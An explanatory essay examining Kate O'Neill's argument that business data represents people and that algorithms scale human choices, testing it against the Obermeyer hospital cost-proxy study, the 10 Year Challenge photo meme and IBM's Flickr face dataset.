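# Kate O'Neill's argument that data and algorithms encode human experience at scale

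## Who Kate O'Neill is and what the argument says

Kate O'Neill is an American writer, speaker and business adviser who argues that the data companies hold stands for the needs and experiences of people, and that using it is therefore a moral act. On O'Neill's account, algorithms carry human choices into machines, and the machines repeat those choices across very large numbers of people, which raises the stakes. O'Neill calls the position tech humanism. She addresses it to the managers, marketers and product designers who decide what to record about customers and what to do with the records. (Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, is someone else.)

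Analytics is the recording and analysis of what customers or users do, such as which pages they open and where they abandon a purchase, to guide business decisions. O'Neill's own term, human data, is broader and covers anything that comes from people or describes them. Her examples in the slides *Using Human Data to Build Better Human Experiences* include location, the paths people take, preferences, purchases, social connections and messages. To encode human choices, values or behaviour is to build them into a machine through its data, goals or rules. A system works at scale when it applies to very many people, so that one design choice is repeated in every case.

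### From linguistics to analytics

O'Neill studied language before she worked with business data. *VenturePeople*, Capps's (2011) profile of her for a Nashville business news site, lists undergraduate work in German and Russian and graduate study of linguistics at San Jose State University. In 1996 Toshiba recruited her to build an intranet, a private website for its staff, which she had no idea how to do, as she later told Word of Mouth's *New York Conversations*. She then went to Netflix, where she was among the first 100 employees and held the first content management role, according to her official biography, KO Insights' *About Kate O’Neill, CSP*.

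Around 2009 O'Neill founded [meta]marketer, an analytics and marketing firm in Nashville. Capps found that in 2011 it had four full-time staff and billed less than $1 million a year, though its clients included the hospital company HCA and the software company Symantec. O'Neill told Capps that the firm combined data analysis with compassion and empathy, and that this set off a "virtuous cycle" between seller and buyer. Her belief that treating customers decently is also profitable therefore predates all her business books. Early in 2014, after a period of personal loss that helped end [meta]marketer, she founded KO Insights, the advisory firm through which she still writes and speaks.

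This history explains the tone of the argument. O'Neill made a living from tracking customers' behaviour and advising companies on it, and she has never argued that companies should stop tracking it. It also explains why she presents her early claims as lessons from her work and life and doesn't cite studies for them.

### How the thesis developed

The phrase "analytics are people" appears in KO Insights' *The Meaningfulness Manifesto*, an undated statement of O'Neill's beliefs. She founded the firm in early 2014 and wrote in the manifesto that she had spent "the past year and a half" on its ideas, so the text dates from about the middle of 2015. In a sentence that already contains almost all of her later argument about data, she wrote that the tracking data businesses use represents the needs and interests of people who have entrusted their information to a company, and that it is a "human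 imperative" not to violate that trust.

*Pixels and Place* (2016) gave a reason to think that the sentence would apply to more and more of business. The book is about how phones, sensors and connected devices merge physical and digital life. O'Neill argued in *The Thing About the Internet of Things*, a KO Insights blog post that preceded the book, that the data connecting the two comes from what people do: their purchases, speech and attention. A connected thermostat records when somebody gets up as well as a room's temperature. In a passage of the book that she reprints in the *Pixels and Place Book Guide* (2025), O'Neill also makes an important correction. She first declares that analytics "are human", then adds, "Or at least, they represent the real needs and genuine interests" of human beings, and calls them "proxies for people".

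*Tech Humanist* (2018) moved the emphasis from data to machines. Greg Epstein quotes O'Neill's definition of tech humanism in *Book Excerpt* (2024), an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic*. By that definition, people encode themselves into machines, whatever they automate will scale, and they need to be aware of what they encode and scale. In *Tech Humanist*, O'Neill also proposed that companies bring business and human objectives as close together as possible, so that automation would spread both. "The future of humanity depends not on benevolent robots but on benevolent businesses," O'Neill writes in the *Tech Humanist Book Guide* (2025).

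O'Neill (2019) explained why she focuses on businesses, rather than governments or engineers, in *The Design of Meaning for the Future of Humanity*, a talk to designers in Australia. She argued that tinkerers may invent things for their own sake, but an invention reaches large numbers of people when a company invests in it and expects a return. She also used her slogan that "experience at scale is culture" and recalled her viral tweet about what companies might learn from the 10 Year Challenge, a craze for posting old and new photographs side by side.

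*A Future So Bright* (2021) applied the 2015 wording to the economy. In an excerpt, KO Insights' *The Economy Is People*, O'Neill credits the COVID-19 pandemic with teaching her that the economy is a set of tools by which people provide for themselves, and that it should measure how efficiently people's problems get solved. "The economy is people" is much closer to being literally true than the earlier slogan, because an economy consists of people working, buying and looking after one another, whereas analytics only represent them. The excerpt also fits a little awkwardly with the earlier work. O'Neill complains that measuring a health crisis in dollars "makes no sense", because the lives and the lost potential are what count, and this amounts to a warning that a number about people can leave out what matters about them.

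In her most recent book, *What Matters Next* (2025), O'Neill asks leaders to weigh the harms of action, meaning what could go wrong if an organisation adopts a technology, against the harms of inaction, meaning what could go wrong if it does not. She adds in *What Matters Next Book Guide* that the harms of inaction grow for as long as a company delays dealing with something it knows to be harmful. Under this test, a company that could use its data to help people and declines to must defend that choice too. The earlier duties, not to exploit and not to betray, could have been read only as restraints.

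Throughout the decade, O'Neill writes for people inside companies, accepts the profit motive, and treats the figures on a manager's screen as traces of someone's life. Over that time, more technology comes between the manager and that life. In 2015 O'Neill worried about an analyst who forgets about the customer. By October 2025, in a talk that KO Insights' *Why We Can't Leave Meaning Up to Machines* introduces, the worry was AI systems in hiring, healthcare, education and justice. O'Neill objects there that such systems have learned from people's words and not from their lived experience. The point also applies to customer data, since a purchase record is a trace of an experience and leaves most of it out.

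### The argument in six steps

O'Neill writes in slogans and stories, and nowhere in these texts sets the reasoning out in order. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. **Most business data is about people.** O'Neill states this. The slides put it at "the vast majority" of the data that drives the world, the 2019 talk at "largely", and neither gives a count.
2. **People entrusted that data to the business.** O'Neill states this in the manifesto.
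3. **Using the data therefore carries duties toward those people.** O'Neill states the conclusion. The reader must supply part of the moral rule that leads to it.
4. **Algorithms encode human choices.** O'Neill states this, most briefly in the slides: "Machines are what we encode of ourselves." Somebody picks the data, and somebody decides which quantity the system should raise.
5. **Automation multiplies those choices.** O'Neill states this often. In the slides she rewrites a remark by Bill Gates about efficiency, so that automation in a fair society magnifies the fairness and in an unjust one the injustice.
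6. **So the duties grow with scale.** The reader must supply this. O'Neill asks people to be aware of what they scale, which is a duty of attention. That the duty gets heavier as the numbers rise is an inference from her texts, though an easy one to draw.

Suppose a supermarket runs a loyalty card, and one customer's records show cheaper bread each month and then no meat. The records are about a person, perhaps one who is short of money (step 1), and the customer handed them over in return for discounts (step 2). It would therefore be wrong for the supermarket to sell a list of such customers to a high-interest lender (step 3). That sale would be a secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one people gave it for. Now suppose an analyst sets up personalization, which means using data about each person to decide what that person sees or is offered. The analyst tells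 the system to send coupons to the customers most likely to spend more as a result (step 4). Customers with no money to spare stop getting coupons, in every branch, every week (step 5). A cashier who held back one poor customer's coupon would have wronged one person, but if the chain has five million cardholders and the rule passes over 2% of them for being poor, it passes over 100,000 people (step 6).

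The example also shows that the argument has two separable parts. Steps 1 to 3 concern data and the people who gave it, while steps 4 and 5 concern machines and the people they affect, who may be different. A program that times traffic lights using road sensors needs no one's personal information, but its designers' choices still affect every driver and pedestrian in the city. Somebody who rejects the claim about trust in step 2 can therefore accept the second part and still conclude that there are duties of some kind. O'Neill combines the two parts because in marketing, where she started, the person who supplies the data is usually also the customer who gets the automated treatment.

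Step 6 needs its own premise, that wronging more people is worse than wronging fewer, which hardly anyone will reject. The summary of Keen On America's *What Makes Us Human?*, a June 2026 interview with the writer and broadcaster Andrew Keen, attributes a stronger claim to O'Neill, that one encounter with a biased algorithm is annoying but a billion of them reshape society. A reshaped society is a different kind of harm from a billion annoyances, so anyone who makes this claim needs to explain how the annoyances lead to it.

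### From representing people to owing them something

In the 2019 talk, O'Neill called "analytics are people" a "shorthand" for remembering that there are real people behind a report. She granted that the phrase sounds "a little green", apparently a nod to the film *Soylent Green* and its last line. She does not defend the literal reading, which is false. A database row has no needs and feels nothing when an analyst deletes it. If the row were the person, protecting the person would always mean keeping the row, but a customer may want it deleted.

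O'Neill's argument depends on the weaker claim, that data represents people's needs and interests. This is plausible in ordinary cases. For example, someone who searches a pharmacy's website for nicotine patches has very likely revealed a real need or interest. Unlike the literal claim, the weaker one also leaves room for error. O'Neill's word "proxies" also suggests this room for error. Among people who build algorithms, a proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as spending in place of medical need, and the two can diverge.

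In *Pixels and Place*, O'Neill argues that data stands in for human beings, so whoever uses it is "honor bound" to treat it respectfully. She links the two claims only with the words "and as such", but the conclusion also needs a moral premise, because representing something does not by itself create a duty. Weather records represent clouds, for example, and people have no duties to clouds.

The manifesto does better because it adds trust. If I leave my house keys with a neighbour, the neighbour takes on obligations that a stranger who finds them doesn't fully share. On this view, a company that accepts a customer's information is in the neighbour's position. O'Neill made a similar point in a newspaper column, KO Insights' *How to get customer data without being creepy*. She encouraged companies to experiment with customer data, but told them not to take "extraordinary license" with the permissions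 customers give.

Trust is a good premise for the loyalty card but a poor one for much other data, because people can entrust only what they know they are handing over. O'Neill's own list of human data includes location and the paths people take, which devices often log without people thinking about it. Companies also buy data from other companies that the customer has never heard of. Step 1 covers all of this data, but step 2, read strictly, covers only the part people knowingly hand over, so the duties in step 3 apply only to that part unless another premise extends them.

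In *Tech Humanist*, O'Neill writes that a humanistic philosophy begins with the agreement that human life is "valuable and worth respecting". Respect for persons is a possible basis for a company's duties because it does not depend on anyone having handed over data, so it also covers data that was bought or silently collected. But respect is a less precise standard than trust. Under trust, a company roughly must not go beyond what the customer had in mind. Respect leaves the limits open, and two honest managers could disagree about whether a well-aimed advertisement is respectful or intrusive.

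O'Neill also has a commercial premise, stated in the manifesto, that empathy toward customers leads to greater profits. If that were always true, no company would need a moral argument. But she does not seem to rest the duty on this premise. She writes that even if firms succeed by using low-level tracking to make advertisements "more persistent and creepy", "we must know we're capable of so much better". The duty is supposed to hold even when breaking it is profitable. That is the right place to apply it, because a manager would notice the duty only in those cases.

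### A humanist's reading and a sceptic's

Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, welcomes O'Neill as an ally. In *Tech Agnostic*, he treats the technology industry as a religion in need of reform, and he sees O'Neill reasoning about technology as humanists do about religion, that people made it and so can answer for it and change it. He connects this view with her Catholic upbringing and her loss of faith, which he says came after the pope declared that women would never be ordained and she could no longer believe in the institution as it was. Epstein writes that her clients sense that some of the technology around them is becoming inhumane but do not know what to do about it in a profit-driven world, and that for them her approach "can be a lifeline". He gives no example of a client whom it helped. He also ties O'Neill more closely to organised, nonreligious humanism than her own definition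 does, since she says in *Tech Humanist* that a humanistic philosophy is not a religious affiliation, political agenda or economic plan.

In his introduction to the 2026 interview, Keen says that we call people fascists if we dislike them and humanists if we like them, and that both words are now meaningless. He then asks whether O'Neill said anything that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, would not have come up with. His skepticism has some merit, because almost anyone could accept a philosophy that starts from "humanity is important", and people with quite different aims from O'Neill's have used the same label. Pocket's *Why Silicon Valley Can’t Fix Itself*, a repost of a 2018 essay, used "tech humanism" for a reform movement inside the industry and described even Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as taking a "tech humanist turn".

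In the interview, O'Neill replied that meaning arises from bodily experience together with language, and that as far as we know only humans have it, while machines process information statistically. That addresses what sets people apart from chatbots, but Keen's complaint was about what a humanist is committed to. Her older texts answer it better. The definition that Epstein quotes makes claims that could be false: that machines carry their makers' choices, and that automation spreads them. The manifesto condemns intrusive advertising built on tracking, which is profitable, so the word "humanist" is not empty, because it forbids something its users would like to do. The six steps of the argument don't use the word at all, so even if O'Neill dropped it, Keen would still have to say which step he rejects.

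## Reading business data as information about people

Step 1 of the argument, that most business data is about people, seems the hardest to reject. But a record about a person can still be wrong, or contain too little information to support what a company does with it. This matters to O'Neill's argument because a manager who wants to respect customers' needs first has to identify those needs from the data.

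### From an abandoned cart to a discount

Suppose a woman shopping online on her phone late one evening puts a $90 pair of child's winter boots in her cart, reaches the delivery page and closes the browser. Perhaps the delivery charge put her off. Perhaps she wanted to check her son's shoe size in the morning, or the boots were for a nephew and her sister had just texted that he already had a pair.

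The shop's log records a product code, a price, a time, an account number and the last page she opened, but not why she left the boots in her cart. If she pays cash for the same boots in the shop's local branch on Saturday, the log will still list an abandoned cart. An analyst also had to choose how long a cart must sit untouched before it counts as "abandoned". Gitelman and Jackson, in *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, quote Geoffrey Bowker's remark that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". The log entry illustrates his remark because it contains somebody's choices before any analysis begins.

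Next, the shop guesses at her motive. Its software labels her price-sensitive because she left on the page that showed the delivery charge. That explanation fits the log, but so do the ones about the shoe size and the nephew. The shop then emails her 10% off, she buys, and its sales report credits the email with an $81 sale. If she was only waiting to check the size, the shop has given away $9 and become more confident in a false belief about her.

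A company can test part of this by withholding the email from a random half of the people who leave carts and comparing the two halves. If the groups are large, and 8% of those who got the email come back and buy against 6% of those who did not, the email caused about two purchases for every hundred people who got it. Roughly six of every eight discounted sales would have happened at full price. The company can learn the email's average effect this way, but not why this woman left.

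The guess need not lead to a discount. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reported that retailers can tailor prices using details as fine as a customer's mouse movements and the products left in an online cart. Lina Khan, the agency's chair at the time, said that retailers frequently use personal information in this way. The law firm BCLP objected in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the main staff report discusses only hypothetical uses, so it is better evidence of what the tools allow than of how often shops use the contents of a cart. The shop pays for a wrong guess that leads to a needless discount, but the customer pays if it leads to a higher price.

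### What an analytics app got wrong about O'Neill

Such guesses can be wrong, as O'Neill found when a social analytics app showed her own account and listed the interests she had in common with herself. She describes the app in *Caution*, a KO Insights blog post warning that "your data may mislead". It got big data and data visualization right, but it also listed parenting, although O'Neill is child-free by choice and has said so in *TIME* magazine. Its other labels included sports, horror and country music, the last of which she blamed mostly on programmers who know only one thing about Nashville. She wrote that anyone who used such labels to target messages to her would miss more often than hit.

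O'Neill calls the parenting label an understandable link. A likely explanation is that people who write about not having children use many of the same words as people who write about having them. If so, the app correctly recorded that she had discussed the subject. Its mistake was to treat that subject as an interest, much as the shop treated an unfinished purchase as a sign of price sensitivity. "Data is just dots," O'Neill writes, and analysis is an attempt to draw lines between or around them that may not produce anything meaningful.

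This is a large concession, because here the data misrepresents several interests of a very public person who works with data for a living. The remaining claim is that data gives evidence about needs and interests, and that the evidence is sometimes poor. O'Neill allows for this when she writes that context matters more as data gets more abstract and open-ended. An order for nicotine patches is better evidence than a topic label on a social media account. Her post is one anecdote about one app, so it can't show how often profiles are wrong.

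The concession weakens the duty less. If data misrepresents people, a company that acts on it owes them checks on its accuracy as well as respect. O'Neill could see her profile and laugh at it, but someone who has tried for years to have a child and keeps getting advertisements for nappies doesn't know which label to complain about.

O'Neill's remedy is for a company to collect data with a use in mind, read it in context, and build in "learning cycles" so that it keeps refining its understanding of its audience. This advice is sensible wherever a wrong guess produces a failure the company can see.

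### Lemov's personal portrait

Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, arrived at almost the same slogan in her 2016 Aeon essay *We need to see the human in the data machine*, published about a year after O'Neill's manifesto. The essay opens by comparing big data to the rations in *Soylent Green*, which turn out to be made of people. Lemov argued against the belief that a large enough data set needs no interpretation. She also argued that defining big data by its volume, velocity and variety leads people to forget how much of it is personal.

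Lemov means "big data is people" in two senses. People's clicks and choices make up the data, and the data then helps shape policies, categories and people's ideas of themselves. The second sense adds to O'Neill's slogan the idea that data can change the people it describes. For example, a shopper who gets a discount whenever she leaves a cart may start doing so on purpose, so the log no longer records hesitation.

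Experientia's *‘Big data is people!’* summarises Lemov's view that the clicks we leave add up to "a personal portrait of our hopes and desires", not an objective measure of who we are. The comparison is useful because a portrait can be recognisable and still be a poor likeness, but it may overstate how much clicks reveal. Lemov herself describes the actions behind the data as "mundane, scarcely thought-through", and a tap on a phone may reveal a desire or only be a mistake. More taps make the portrait more detailed but not necessarily more accurate.

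### When cost stood in for illness

A bad marketing profile usually does little harm beyond a wasted coupon. The best-known study of a more serious misreading concerns software used by US hospitals. Hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Industry estimates from the time suggested that such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

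In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, inputs and goal of one widely used algorithm. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the current year. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

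The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Tests of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also indicated worse health among Black patients. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, actual costs came to $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The gap in health arose because the algorithm used cost as a proxy for need, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggested other causes for the lower spending, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

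To estimate who lost out, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a world without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically flagged rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the algorithm's target from cost to illness, which had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% under one trained to predict chronic conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly attributes the larger rise to this change of target. Neither result measures who received help, because doctors had a say in enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black.

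The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. The same kinds of records could therefore be used to assess patients' needs much better, which supports O'Neill's premise. However, her learning cycles would have missed the problem if the company had compared predicted costs with actual costs, because the predictions were right. A learning cycle corrects errors in whatever the company measures, and this company measured costs rather than patients' needs.

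### Newer work on proxies

Those figures describe one product from the 2010s, but organisations still often use cost data to allocate resources and identify high-risk patients, according to *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025).

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that a conventional check would have approved cost because it reliably measures how much care people use. They object that cost cannot ethically stand in for need where access to care is unequal. They also warn that a record of "no disease" sometimes means that nobody tested for it. This warning applies to the Obermeyer study's own measure of illness, a count of chronic conditions, which mostly covers illnesses that a doctor has found. Black patients in the sample averaged fewer outpatient visits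 than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the study reported.

Data can represent people better when it is based on what they report. Adebamowo and colleagues, whose article is a viewpoint with no new data, also cite a study in which researchers used knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. The resulting score accounted for much more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did.

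Other fields have the same difficulty. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a UK benefits department that wanted to predict fraud but used claims containing an inaccuracy as its proxy, which included honest mistakes. Coston proposes a test for use before an algorithm is launched. The analyst names an outcome the algorithm may predict and one it must not, such as race, and checks whether the algorithm's errors are reliably smaller on the permitted outcome. In an admissions example, an algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race, though Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive. The hospital algorithm would probably have passed such a test for race, because it was built to predict spending and did so accurately. The test could have caught its problem only if the analyst had named cost as the forbidden outcome, which would have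 required already knowing that cost was the problem.

Checking a target does not always take a large data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, which compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But AEquity can choose only among recorded outcomes.

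### Machines, stock and averages

Plenty of business data isn't about people. An IEEE Spectrum article on "dark" data, which companies store and never use, lists idle sensor readings and temporary network routing information alongside users' GPS coordinates. A faulty temperature log from a supermarket freezer may lead to spoiled food, but it doesn't misrepresent anyone. O'Neill could reply that the log is still about people because people installed the freezer and will eat what is in it. But if every record counts as a person, the premise doesn't help a manager decide which records need care.

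It is better to limit Step 1 to records that describe people and records that a company uses to make decisions about them. The second kind belongs because a new use can change what a record is about. The times at which a freezer door opened are maintenance data until a supervisor uses them to check how long a worker's breaks last. This limit weakens O'Neill's argument only slightly, since most of her readers work with data about customers.

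Averages fit O'Neill's argument less well, because an average may not describe any real person. If shoppers buy 2.4 children's items per order on average, a manager who tries to picture the person behind that number will picture someone who doesn't exist. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found a related problem in artificial records that Obermeyer's team had generated from the originals and released. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic conditions. On average it predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, against 1.36 observed. But when they sorted patients into five groups by similarity, the prediction was wrong in every group. It was 0.78 conditions too low in the sickest group, which held about a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high in the other four. Because the records are artificial,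 these numbers don't describe the real patients, but they show that a prediction can be almost exactly right on average and still be wrong for every group.

Some facts about people, however, appear only in aggregate. A 26% gap in illness, for example, can't be seen in any single patient's file. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar problem with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the alarm before anyone independent evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians had not noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

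The objection therefore limits the premise without refuting it. An average represents a population, not an individual customer, but the company still owes something to the people in that population. However, O'Neill's habit of remembering the real person behind the report would not have exposed the hospital algorithm's error, because finding it required comparing groups.

### Questions to ask of a dataset

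Five questions follow for an analyst. O'Neill supplies some of them, and the studies supply or sharpen the rest.

- **Who is in it?** This is O'Neill's question, and the point of her slogan. In the shop's log the honest answer is "accounts", and two parents may share one.
- **Who is missing?** This comes from the evidence. In The MIT Press Reader's *The Myth of Objective Data*, researchers who collected step counts admit that their categories for how people walk took no account of people with physical disabilities. Likewise, a shopper whose screen reader cannot open the shop's website never abandons a cart.
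- **What did someone measure, and in place of what?** The Obermeyer study is the main source for this one. Adebamowo and colleagues add that the proxy should track the real quantity in every population to which a model will apply.
- **What did someone infer?** O'Neill raises this in *Caution*, where she asks for context and repeated correction. The hospital case adds that the correction must use something other than the proxy, such as blood tests where the proxy is cost, or a question to the shopper where it is an abandoned cart.
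- **Whom will the decision affect?** O'Neill asks this through her harms of action and harms of inaction. The evidence adds that the analyst should answer group by group and look on both sides of any cut-off, because the patients who lost most from the hospital's score were among those it did not flag.

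## Collecting personal data: privacy and consent

An analyst could ask all five questions about data the company should never have collected. O'Neill's best-known comments on collection began with a joke about a social media craze. The craze is a good test of her premise about trust because people shared their photos willingly, and only the later use was in doubt.

### The 10 Year Challenge

In January 2019, millions of people posted a photo of themselves from about ten years earlier next to a recent one. CBS News' *Is the "10 Year Challenge" on Facebook a privacy scheme* reports 5.2 million engagements on Facebook in three days, a measure that usually includes likes and comments as well as posts. On 12 January O'Neill tweeted that ten years ago she would probably have played along, but that now she was pondering how the data "could be mined to train facial recognition algorithms". She later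 called this a "flippant tweet", according to ClickOrlando (2019), but it went viral, and the following Tuesday WIRED published her essay on the subject.

In the essay, O'Neill imagined someone who wants to train software to predict how faces age. That person needs pictures of many people, ideally taken a known number of years apart. Facebook already had years of profile pictures, but users don't always post them in date order, and some show a child, a car or a pet. People who joined the challenge sorted the pictures themselves by choosing two of their own face and putting them side by side, often with the years in a caption. O'Neill said in Marketplace's *Could a meme be helping facial recognition software?* (2019) that platforms sometimes remove the date a photo was taken, so the caption might restore it.

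Some of the uses she suggested were good, such as using software that predicts ageing to help find children who have been missing for years. In an NPR interview reported in KQED's *How Your 10-Year Challenge Photos Could Be Used Against You*, she noted that police in India had identified thousands of missing children in a few days with face recognition. But she wrote that a health insurer might charge more, or refuse cover, if a customer seemed to be ageing faster than others of the same age. CBS News found no evidence that insurers were doing this. Advertisers might also be interested, and Hackett (2019), in *Challenging Facebook's '#10YearChallenge'*, imagined retirement advertisements that show the viewer's own aged face in a lovely home.

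### Whether the photos would have been useful

Facebook replied that users had started the meme, that the company gained nothing from it and that the photos were already on its site. Hackett disagreed in part, because many older people had joined Facebook only recently and were probably uploading pictures the company did not already have.

The fullest rebuttal of O'Neill's essay was Search Engine Journal's *Yes, Facebook's '10 Year Challenge' WAS Just a Harmless Meme*. Its author argued that Facebook didn't need the photos. By 2014 the company had trained a system called DeepFace on 4.4 million tagged pictures of 4,030 people, about 1,100 each, and it could match faces with 97.25% accuracy. The author also found that about 70 of the top 100 images under one of the meme's hashtags showed drawings, animals, objects and logos instead of people, which would make very poor training data.

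Both arguments are weaker than they look. DeepFace judges whether two photos show the same person, while O'Neill was mainly asking about software that predicts how a face will change. The hashtag count was informal, as its author admits, and jokes may well be overrepresented among the top posts. Face-detection software could also discard the logos.

Research on ageing faces provides a better objection, because researchers could already do this work without the meme. In *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (2017), researchers used only 10,670 photos to train a system that makes faces look older or younger, and they did not need two photos of the same person. Datasets showing the same people at different ages also existed already. *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (2018) describes one with 163,496 photos of 2,000 celebrities, taken up to ten years apart.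 The meme did offer photos of many more people, and more ordinary ones. However, the 2017 team collected 7,670 of its photos from the web and estimated some of the ages from captions, so O'Neill was right that a caption can make a public photo more useful for training.

She answered her critics later that month in a KO Insights blog post, *Preparing for the Next 10+ Years*. She wrote that the tweet was "a thought experiment, not an accusation". She doubted that Facebook had started the meme, but she would not vouch for the company after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy obtained data on as many as 87 million users. She thought that how the data could be used mattered far more than who might be collecting it.

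Who collects the photos matters more than O'Neill allows, although the meme's origin hardly matters because anyone can copy a public photo. Facebook already had tags and upload dates, so the captions were worth less to Facebook than to an outsider copying pictures from the site. An outsider has also made no promises to the people in the pictures, so those people have little to hold the outsider to.

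### The caricature challenge and "we know the answer is yes"

In early February 2026 people began asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to draw them. According to Free Press Journal's *5 Times The ChatGPT AI Caricature Viral Trend Went Horribly Wrong*, they uploaded photos and asked for a caricature of themselves and their job "based on everything you know about me". O'Neill responded in KO Insights' *When Training Data Becomes Targeting Data* (2026) that the question in 2019 was whether people's data might train face recognition, and that in 2026 "we know the answer is yes". She adds that the playful photos people share "feed systems used to identify protesters" and to monitor marginalised communities.

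O'Neill conflates claims that need separate evidence. It is well established that face recognition systems have been trained on public photos. DeepFace was trained on Facebook users' pictures. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) describes MegaFace, a public dataset for face recognition with 4.7 million faces of 672,000 people, all from the photo-sharing site Flickr. IBM took nearly a million more faces from Flickr.

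O'Neill gives no evidence that anyone trained face recognition on photos from the 10 Year Challenge, and she names no dataset, company or product that used them. Companies seldom publish lists of what they train on, so it may have happened without becoming public. But she has shown only that it was possible, as she had already done in 2019.

The caricature photos are a different case. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on what people submit to ChatGPT unless they opt out, and its page on consumer services lists images among that content. Some of the photos have therefore probably helped to train OpenAI's models. However, training a chatbot on a selfie is different from training software to pick that face out of a crowd, and O'Neill offers no evidence that OpenAI has done the latter.

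Her claim about surveillance has the least support. The essay's only specific case is a passage from *Tech Humanist* about Amazon selling face recognition to police in Orlando and to a county in Oregon. The sales show that police bought the technology, but not whose photos trained it. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, the company may share personal data with governments when the law requires it, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Police could therefore obtain a particular user's photos, but this doesn't show that caricature uploads routinely supply a surveillance system. OpenAI also says it does not sell users' data, though a policy doesn't show what a company has actually done.

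A photo can also be used for surveillance without being used to train an AI model. Clearview AI, a US company, copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites so that police could search them by face. A selfie posted beside its caricature could end up in a similar collection, but that risk comes from posting it publicly, whether or not its owner also gave it to ChatGPT.

O'Neill also changed her position on motives. In 2019 she told Marketplace that the meme "could be perfectly innocuous in reality". In 2026 she wrote that viral challenges "are never just about the immediate output" and that they are about building datasets. Nothing in the essay supports "never". She could have made her case by saying only that public photos have trained face recognition, that police use it, and that people who join a challenge can't tell where their pictures will go.

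### Conditions for collecting data, and IBM's million faces

O'Neill has not published a code for collecting data, but her posts contain four conditions.

- **Known purpose.** People should understand what a company wants their data for.
- **Limits on secondary use.** The company should keep to the uses people agreed to and not "overstep what we understood to be our contract".
- **A way to revoke consent.** In KO Insights' *Online presence data as human rights risk*, she asks how people can pull their data back or lock it down.
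- **Attention to who bears the risk.** She writes that surveillance falls hardest on activists, immigrants, religious minorities and people of colour. In KO Insights' *When Does Presence Become Permission?*, she also asks leaders what they owe the most vulnerable users when a system fails.

IBM's dataset is a good test of these conditions because its aim was respectable. Face recognition made more mistakes about women and people with darker skin, partly because the training photos showed mostly white men. In *Diversity in Faces* (2019), IBM's researchers annotated 0.97 million faces with facial measurements, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender, so that others could study such differences. IBM told Axios that the project was for research and not commercial purposes (*IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images*, 2019).

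*If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, a CNN article republished by CBS News, describes how Jessamyn West, a librarian in rural Vermont, learned from an NBC News story that IBM had used her pictures. One of them, uploaded in 2013, showed a school friend's family eating ice cream. West had chosen a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission that lets others reuse a work, but she had not imagined this purpose. She said she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all".

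The licence did not limit secondary use in the way O'Neill wants. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, told CNN that the licences were not designed to protect privacy. They had almost the opposite effect, because IBM downloaded only pictures with a Creative Commons licence. As *IBM Diversity in Faces* points out, this made people who shared generously more likely to end up in the dataset.

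Revoking consent was difficult too. IBM said anyone could opt out, but only by email, and it offered no tool for checking whether a picture was in the dataset. West had to use one that NBC had built. NBC's reporter, quoted by Santa Clara University, called it "almost impossible" to get photos removed. The chip maker Nvidia handled a similar problem better by letting people check whether its set of 70,000 Flickr faces included theirs and explaining how to have a photo removed. But removing a photo doesn't delete copies that other researchers have already downloaded or undo the training of a finished model.

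West chose the licence, but the risk fell on her friend's two toddlers, who had no say and whose faces IBM could measure. Another photographer sued IBM under an Illinois law on biometric data, seeking $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one.

IBM could have met more of O'Neill's conditions by writing to the photographers first and asking them to check with the people pictured. That would have been slow and expensive for a million photos, and the people who agreed might have been less varied. If IBM had dropped the project instead, researchers would have had less material for finding out who face recognition works poorly for. Under O'Neill's test of the harms of inaction, that loss is a harm, but the test doesn't determine whether it is large enough to justify using people's faces without asking.

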